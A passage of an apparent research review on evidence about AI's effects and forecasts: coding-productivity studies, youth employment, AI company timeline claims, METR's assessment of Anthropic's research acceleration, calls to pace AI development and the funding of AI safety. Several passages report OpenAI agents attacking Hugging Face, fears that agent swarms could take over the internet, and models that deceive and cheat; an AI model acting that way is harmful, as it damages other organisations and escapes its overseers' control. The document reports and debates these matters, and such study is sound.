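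Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may have been unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question. Biology benchmarks can hide this problem because experts write the questions in technical language. People in the UK medical trial also struggled to get good help from LLMs. Harder test questions would not have revealed either problem, because the failures came partly from what people asked and what they did with the answers.

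LLMs could still help someone trying to make a weapon, despite the laboratory trial's result. Participants with more practice might have got more out of the models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even the successful participants might not have managed the whole process alone.

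### A company that tried to double its output

Trials rarely last long enough to show how an organisation changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually check before it is merged.

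The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI. They then adjusted for the change in output among the developer's colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If one developer's output rises by 30% while those colleagues' output rises by 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18%. At the level of AI use in April 2026, AI multiplied output by an estimated 1.46.

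Even that figure is uncertain. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with developers who had not yet started using AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate AI's effect because they attribute much of a company-wide surge in early 2026 to the date instead of to AI. Nobody assigned AI at random, so developers who started using it may also have changed how they worked in other ways.

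He et al. found that developers' output at one company rose by about 12% when they first used AI and took about nine months to double. They could not tell whether the developers were getting better at using AI or the AI itself was improving, because Anthropic released three new models in the same period. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. These patterns may partly explain METR's 2025 result, since METR tested AI on large, mature projects and most of its developers were new to Cursor.

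There was little sign that developers gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Bug fixes increased even more than new features, but the records don't show whether the bugs were old or came from AI-written code.

Checking all this code became the new problem. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to about 21%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in open-source projects, where most pull requests that people made with AI closed without any explicit review.

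Counting only merged pull requests would have missed this change. Developers did not reverse a larger share of code changes, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues could not measure how many defects got through or how hard the new code will be to maintain. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI, because it set no limit on spending. Between July 2025 and April 2026, its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, more than ten times as fast as the number of pull requests.

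### Why more code has not meant much more software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked both pull requests and the later steps towards a finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' output changed over about 30 weeks.

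Looking back a year avoids comparing AI users with people who might be using AI privately. However, other changes over that year could be mistaken for effects of AI. Demirer and colleagues also tried the method on two programming tools that do not use AI and found only very small effects, which makes this less of a worry.

They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete that suggests code as a person types, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work largely on their own.

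| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a "weak-link" model. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, such as reviewing the code. If the two are poor substitutes, more code is of little use without more people to check it. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A* while the effort at the next stage stays the same. The output of the next stage then grows by a factor of

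[*θA*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage depends on the previous stage's output, and *σ* measures how easily that output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, for example, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by about 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

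The model fits the pattern, but other explanations are possible. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose, which would inflate the number of lines. Some software may take more than 30 weeks to reach release. Demirer and colleagues also had to leave most developers out of the estimate for releases, because those developers had released nothing in the weeks before adopting AI. The estimate therefore misses people who released their first software with AI's help.

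Some of those people may appear in the data on four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A larger share of new apps now attracts hardly any users. Many may not be very good, or people may not have found them yet. The figures leave out software that companies write for their own use.

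Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found another large gap between use and output. They trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (short blocks of code) in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the US but raised developers' output by only 3.6%. A likely reason is that AI wrote a lot of code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

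These results matter to forecasters because AI research also has several stages. If people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, faster coding will speed up research by less than it speeds up coding. But in the weak-link model, a stage stops holding back the others once AI can do it without human review. The company that He and colleagues studied has already begun letting AI review and approve some code. It is reasonable to expect more of this, but estimating how soon AI could take over the later stages requires forecasting.

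### Young workers and remote work

If AI lets companies do the same work with fewer people, employment data should eventually show it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. According to Brookings, researchers in studies like this combine employment records with a measure of how exposed each occupation is to AI or how much its workers use it. Measuring exposure often involves judging which tasks AI can do.

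Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The 19% is a gap between the two groups of occupations, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups had started at 100 and less exposed occupations had grown to 125, a 19% gap would put exposed occupations at about 101. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Among young workers, the gap has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

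Companies may be hiring fewer young people for reasons other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Lambert and Schindler (2026) point to remote work in *The Broken Ladder*. Many jobs that can be done from home are also exposed to AI, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to AI. Lambert and Schindler used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated both effects together, the link between remote work and fewer junior hires remained, but the link with AI became much weaker and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

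The timing also supports their explanation. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Temple University (2026) describes a study by economist Joshua Mask in which new workers in jobs suited to remote work earned less than other new workers, while exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect.

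This evidence makes it doubtful that AI caused the whole decline, but AI may have made an existing decline worse. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured kept widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. The studies also measure different things. When a company stops hiring juniors, hiring figures change at once, but total employment may take years to change much, and the pay of the people it does hire may not change.

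The two explanations may work together. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work put routine office tasks into machine-readable form, which would have made them easier to hand over to AI. The two effects would be easiest to separate in jobs that are exposed to AI but hard to do from home. There are probably few such jobs, because the two kinds of exposure overlap so much. An estimate close to zero may therefore mean that AI had little effect, or that the data did not allow its effect to be separated from that of remote work.

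## What have AI companies said about near-term transformative AI, and what has it changed?

Leaders of AI companies have often said that AI could match or surpass the best human experts within a few years. They rarely use the term "transformative AI", but the systems they describe would almost certainly qualify. These leaders know things that most forecasters don't, because they can use models that outsiders haven't seen. They also need investors, customers and governments to believe in the technology, so it matters exactly what they said, whether it came true and who acted on it.

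### What the companies predicted

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI has historically defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, according to TIME. Altman gave no date for AGI, but he thought it possible that AI agents would start to "join the workforce" during 2025 and make a real difference to companies' output. About two weeks later, he tried to calm online rumours that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*.

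Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" for systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can do anything a person can do at a computer, and can work on a complex task for hours, days or weeks. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that such systems could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Five months later, Anthropic stated this forecast much more firmly, though not consistently. On a web page summarising its advice to the White House, Anthropic cited Amodei's essay and wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the formal submission, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

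These are three different forecasts. Someone who read only the web page would think Anthropic considered powerful AI more likely than not by early 2027. In the formal submission, Anthropic presented 2027 as only possible but January 2029 as certain. Anthropic attached no probability to any of these dates, so anyone who cites "Anthropic's timeline" should say which sentence they mean.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI published two internal goals: an AI research "intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". A goal isn't quite a forecast, because a company may set itself a target it expects to miss. But the first goal was due in less than a year, which makes it easier to check than most statements about AGI.

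### Predictions whose dates have come

Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September 2025. In November, Greenblatt judged that the prediction had not come true, though he found the details complicated. Anthropic later said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. So eight months after the deadline, Anthropic was still not claiming 90% even for its own code, though its programmers probably use AI more than those at almost any other company. Amodei's 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes the weaker claim that AI writes "most of the code at major AI companies".

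The prediction was wrong, but by less than it might seem. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025, so someone who expected little change would have been much further off. A more serious problem is that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. Greenblatt pointed out that Anthropic's employees reported a speed-up of only 20% to 40% in 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

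Altman's statement about agents is harder to grade because he said only that they "may" join the workforce. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned website, marks it as missed, along with Amodei's prediction about code and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Agents may simply have been late, since output at the software company that He and colleagues studied had roughly doubled by April 2026.

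By September 2026 the website had settled five forecasts and found one correct, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This 20% rate can't be generalized to all AI forecasts, because the site logs the "loudest" predictions, and people who make extreme predictions tend to get the most attention. One of the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists, is not a recent statement by the head of a company.

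In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an AI research "intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, it estimated that its agents were still completing fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both claims can be true if the agents get a lot of direction. An intern who needed that much help might still be useful, but OpenAI itself set the goal, defined it and judged the result.

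### Testing Anthropic's forecast before 2027

Anthropic's forecast isn't due yet, and its wording leaves room for argument about what would fulfill it. In November 2025 Greenblatt tried to make it testable. He reasoned that AI this capable could do virtually all AI research and development without people, so he would consider the forecast wrong if AI systems obviously could not do so by the start of July 2027. He assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, since "we expect" suggests more and "could" suggests less. His own estimate was about 6%.

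If the forecast was right, though, July 2027 would be too late for governments to find out, so Greenblatt worked backwards to find earlier milestones. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which he judged that powerful AI arrives in September 2027, and compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time so that it arrived in March 2027 instead. On this schedule, AI would surpass human programmers at AI companies around mid-November 2026.

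There is no public sign that the milestone on Greenblatt's schedule was met. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's November assessment as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. Anthropic never endorsed Greenblatt's schedule, so missing a milestone on it doesn't refute the company's forecast. But progress would have to be even more sudden than Greenblatt assumed for powerful AI to arrive by March.

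The best reason to take the forecast seriously comes from mathematics. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. That would arguably meet Anthropic's standard in one discipline, but the standard must be met in most disciplines, and in METR's November tests, models were still weak at some work that a computer can't check.

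### How the companies measure their own acceleration

AI companies support their more recent claims with internal records, such as the figure for merged code. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what Anthropic's growing code output implies about its researchers. He presents the result as his own opinion and says others at METR disagree.

The argument depends on how much other work the code requires. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so their code output could at most double. If output more than doubles, either the extra code is replacing some of the other work or people are writing code they would once have considered not worth the effort. In the second case, a company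 might test many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

Anthropic's other headline figure is the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But people probably handed over the easiest research first, so the rest may take longer to hand over than the first 26% did.

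The most dramatic numbers come from surveys of staff. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. The company as a whole would also speed up by less than its individual staff. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%.

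In May, METR (2026) had already criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The argument also overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence.

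METR's November assessment goes much further. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration, but by autumn its published estimates were rising quickly. METR's estimates were higher still, though they depended heavily on which models it included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the less favourable variants as well as the main result.

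| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

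METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but it is less sure what did. AI probably accounts for most of it now, but Lorica notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Like time horizons, the benchmarks are also limited because they use tasks with easily checked answers.

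Outsiders can check only part of this. They can test released models, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November, but that team found that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Outsiders can't count Anthropic's code, repeat its ratings of who led a project or test its unreleased models. They also can't read METR's full report of about 100 pages, because Anthropic redacted parts of it. McCandlish says publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. This is reasonable, but it means the public is being asked to accept an alarming conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it. Zvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

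OpenAI and Naam interpret the company's data differently. OpenAI presents its charts as evidence that AI is accelerating its research, while Naam points to the slow growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's agents on real tasks. Zvi reports that OpenAI also published perplexity figures for its models in November and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a lower score is better. The measure is precise, but two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and count words in the same way. Perplexity also doesn't measure how well a model can plan an experiment.

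### The call to slow down

AI company employees published a letter on pacing AI development in July 2026. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason for the appeal was an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

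Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

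Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. He thinks a pause made "little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His argument for slowing down therefore combines both kinds of research, because his urgency comes from a forecast about future systems and he wants to use the extra time to experiment on current models.

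Amodei's reasoning is persuasive about the value of time but less persuasive about 2023, because he considers only what a pause would have allowed researchers to learn about the models themselves. Researchers could also have used a pause to build better tests, and governments could have used it to write laws, which might have left them better prepared for the models of 2026.

According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI too would let in independent evaluators. President Trump, however, rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

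Amodei takes the Cold War agreements on limiting nuclear missiles as a model for a "speed limit" on self-improving AI. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that such a limit would be harder to verify. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies might solve this problem in the United States, but it is much harder to see how they would get into Chinese companies.

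At the end of November, Amodei published a sequel with proposals for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules on the overall pace of development. According to Hot Air's summary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. These rules would cover models that the public never sees, which most methods of studying deployed systems cannot reach. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable.

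He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The delay is more than a promise, but six weeks is short for a company that, by METR's estimate, had just made two years' progress in one. If progress continues at that doubled speed, a complete six-week pause would forgo as much progress as the company used to make in 12 weeks, and work on existing models presumably continued during the delay.

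### Who acted on the companies' statements

These statements have most clearly influenced other AI companies. Altman publicly committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators in reply to Amodei, and by November OpenAI had some, which Zvi describes in *AI #195* as "somewhat embedded". Amodei thinks companies copy each other's safety practices partly to compete for staff. He asks people who choose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's success, but the reaction to his September essay is consistent with what he says.

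Company data also affected independent forecasters. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project moved its timeline five months earlier after METR's assessment. The data METR had examined persuaded these forecasters more than anything Amodei wrote. But Anthropic chose to give METR access and controlled what it could publish.

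The effect on careers is harder to establish. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, turned its attention to AGI in 2025. Company leaders were then predicting AGI within a few years, but independent forecasters were also publishing short timelines, and the models were visibly improving. The timing alone doesn't show which of these mattered most. The same problem arises in explaining why donors put more money into preparing for advanced AI.

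Companies sent their predictions directly to governments. Anthropic's 2025 submission used the prospect of powerful AI to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies, government testing of models for threats to national security, and 50 gigawatts of new electrical power for AI by 2027. The submission estimated that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by then. Anthropic also used its forecast to argue for better economic data, including improvements to the Census Bureau's surveys. Researchers who study deployed systems need such data too, to measure the effects of AI already in use.

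Seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Amodei writes "advocated similar steps" to embedded evaluators. The evidence that his essay led to the accord is weak. He doesn't claim that it did, Trump had dismissed his main proposal, and the attack on Hugging Face had given the government a reason to act before the essay appeared. There is better evidence that another company leader, Alexandr Wang, influenced Representative Ansari, who called for a pause after his statement about superintelligence, though she may have held these views already.

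Believing that powerful AI is close can lead a government to speed up or slow down. In 2025 Anthropic told the US government that powerful AI was close and that America must strengthen its "dominance" in AI. In 2026 Amodei said AI was advancing too fast, though he still wanted to keep China behind. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" fits the first message but conflicts with the second. A mathematical model of an AI race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, helps explain why. In the model, the larger the advantage from winning, the fewer the situations in which two rational competitors would agree to slow down. By describing AI as a source of overwhelming power, companies may have made the slowdown agreement Amodei wants harder to reach.

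### The charge of self-interest

Sociologists have long studied how promises about new technologies attract money and support. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) applies this work to AGI. It argues that ordinary hype makes people think an opportunity will soon disappear, so they invest before they have good evidence, and that interest usually fades when the product disappoints. "Deep hype" lasts longer, on this account, because it promises a transformation of civilisation at some vague future date, and nobody can check that promise now.

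Hype also lasts longer when its promises are vague. If a drug such as insulin fails at its specific job, everyone can tell. Promoters of a technology that might do almost anything can attract many different investors and change their promises when one use disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists profit from this uncertainty and present extreme risks as an ethical duty by claiming to protect humanity's future.

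The theory fits Altman's undated claim about AGI quite well. It fits Anthropic's forecast less well, because "late 2026 or early 2027" was less than two years away when the company published it. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes people who portray regulation as obsolete, whereas Amodei is asking for more of it. The paper is theoretical and draws on statements by people in the industry, so it can show how such statements might attract money but not how much they attracted. It also can't be used to distinguish false promises from true ones, because an accurate forecast of powerful AI would excite investors too.

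David Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, makes a charge that fits Amodei better in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he argues that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first. Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that evaluators inside a company can stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government can impose heavy fines. If AI evaluators earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, someone with a stake in the company will probably be paying them.

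Critics on the right agree with much of this. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. It also alleges that METR has ties to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy, one of METR's funders. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them.

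These connections are a good reason to want more evaluators with other funding, but they aren't evidence that METR got its answer wrong. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report in May, and in November it reported that the company was accelerating while its head was calling for a slowdown. A captured evaluator would probably have done neither. METR does lack authority, because Anthropic could decide what METR saw and published, and this supports Karpf's argument that the government should be involved.

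A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up. Jacob Coxon gave up his job at Anthropic and has pledged to donate his equity. Amodei's warnings don't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose to 17% above the offer price when they began trading on 19 November, the Business Times reports. Investors may have ignored the warnings, or they may have taken them as a sign that Anthropic's technology was extraordinarily powerful. The six-week training delay is a better example of a real sacrifice, but only Anthropic knows how much it lost.

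Amodei's defenders can also point out that independent forecasters increasingly agree with him, but their agreement is weaker support because much of the newest evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Insiders know more than outsiders, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a warning is well informed or just convenient for the company. A company's motives are a reason to check its claims, but they don't settle whether those claims are true, since a company may profit from a forecast that turns out to be right.

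Executives who reject the urgency also have commercial interests. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train AI, so it would probably lose sales if they slowed down. Dismissing Amodei's warning because of self-interest would mean dismissing Huang's reassurance too.

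## What does a focus on future capabilities cost?

Critics mainly complain that the emphasis on future AI distracts people from the harm AI does now, takes money and staff from other research, pushes governments to prepare for a future that may never come, and leaves science with failed predictions and a badly defined goal. Some of these complaints are about companies trying to build such AI rather than people trying to predict it.

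### Distraction

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the editors compared warnings of catastrophe to "a magician's sleight of hand" that distracts from the real issues. They added that the idea of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. A month earlier, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had written that focusing on "long-term imagined risks" does a disservice to the people AI already affects.

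The complaint that a focus on future capabilities distracts from current harms could mean several things. The public might worry less about biased software, legislators might hold hearings on extinction instead of on hiring tools, and regulators might recruit the wrong experts. Researchers have properly tested only the effect on the public.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing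 style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People considered these harms more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

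One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, and the estimate was precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely.

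This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms. But participants read the headlines once, whereas newspaper readers see such stories for years. The survey also asked directly about immediate harms, which would have given participants a reminder of them that people don't get when they read about extinction in the news.

The post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues,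 who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

Researchers could count hearings, bills and enforcement actions to test whether warnings about extinction reduce the time legislators spend on AI's present harms. They would still have to estimate what legislators would have done without the warnings. Some legislators may have taken an interest in AI only because of the warnings, which could then have increased the time spent on present harms as well.

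The best reply to the complaint is that the same work can address both current problems and future threats. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Price adds that regulation has to deal with both, and that decisions made now may limit later choices. People can therefore combine the two concerns, but a legislative committee with time for one hearing still has to choose a subject.

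Another version of the complaint is that talk of rogue machines could let AI companies off too lightly. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) object to reports that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" when they attacked Hugging Face. They argue that OpenAI was fully responsible because it had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the agents running for weeks with too little supervision. But people can hold OpenAI responsible and still worry about what more capable agents would do, and Amodei used the attack to argue for closer outside scrutiny of AI companies.

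Warnings of extinction may also fail to move the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that such warnings had not produced lasting public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. However, they wrote in November 2025, before the 2026 resignations and calls for a slowdown, so their conclusions about what moves the public may be out of date.

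### Money and staff

Money spent on research into future capabilities can't also pay for other research, so the focus must have some cost. How much of that cost falls on researchers who study deployed systems depends on where the money would otherwise have gone.

The best funding figures are for AI safety, which is much broader than forecasting. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November, lists 13 charitable funders and estimates how much each gives to AI safety.

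| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Eight others | About $67 million | About $202 million |

These add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. By comparison, *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017.

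The totals are rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to each other, and Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, not just those from AI. A summer edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected $350 million from Longview by doubling the amount for half a year, but by November the estimate was $200 million. The totals also leave out what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety research.

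In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the field had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and 500 worked in areas such as policy and advocacy.

Very few of them were forecasters. Epoch AI, AI Impacts and the AI Futures Project, which do a lot of forecasting, together had about 33 staff, or 3% of the total. Including everyone at METR, which also runs trials with programmers, raises the share to about 6%. Most of the technical researchers worked on subjects such as alignment, jailbreaking and robustness, which mostly involves experiments on existing models.

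The staff figures also include 15 workers each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both known for studying AI's present effects on society. An employee of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence commented that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff did work relevant to transformative AI. Another reader thought the count missed many safety researchers at universities and other organisations that don't call themselves AI safety groups.

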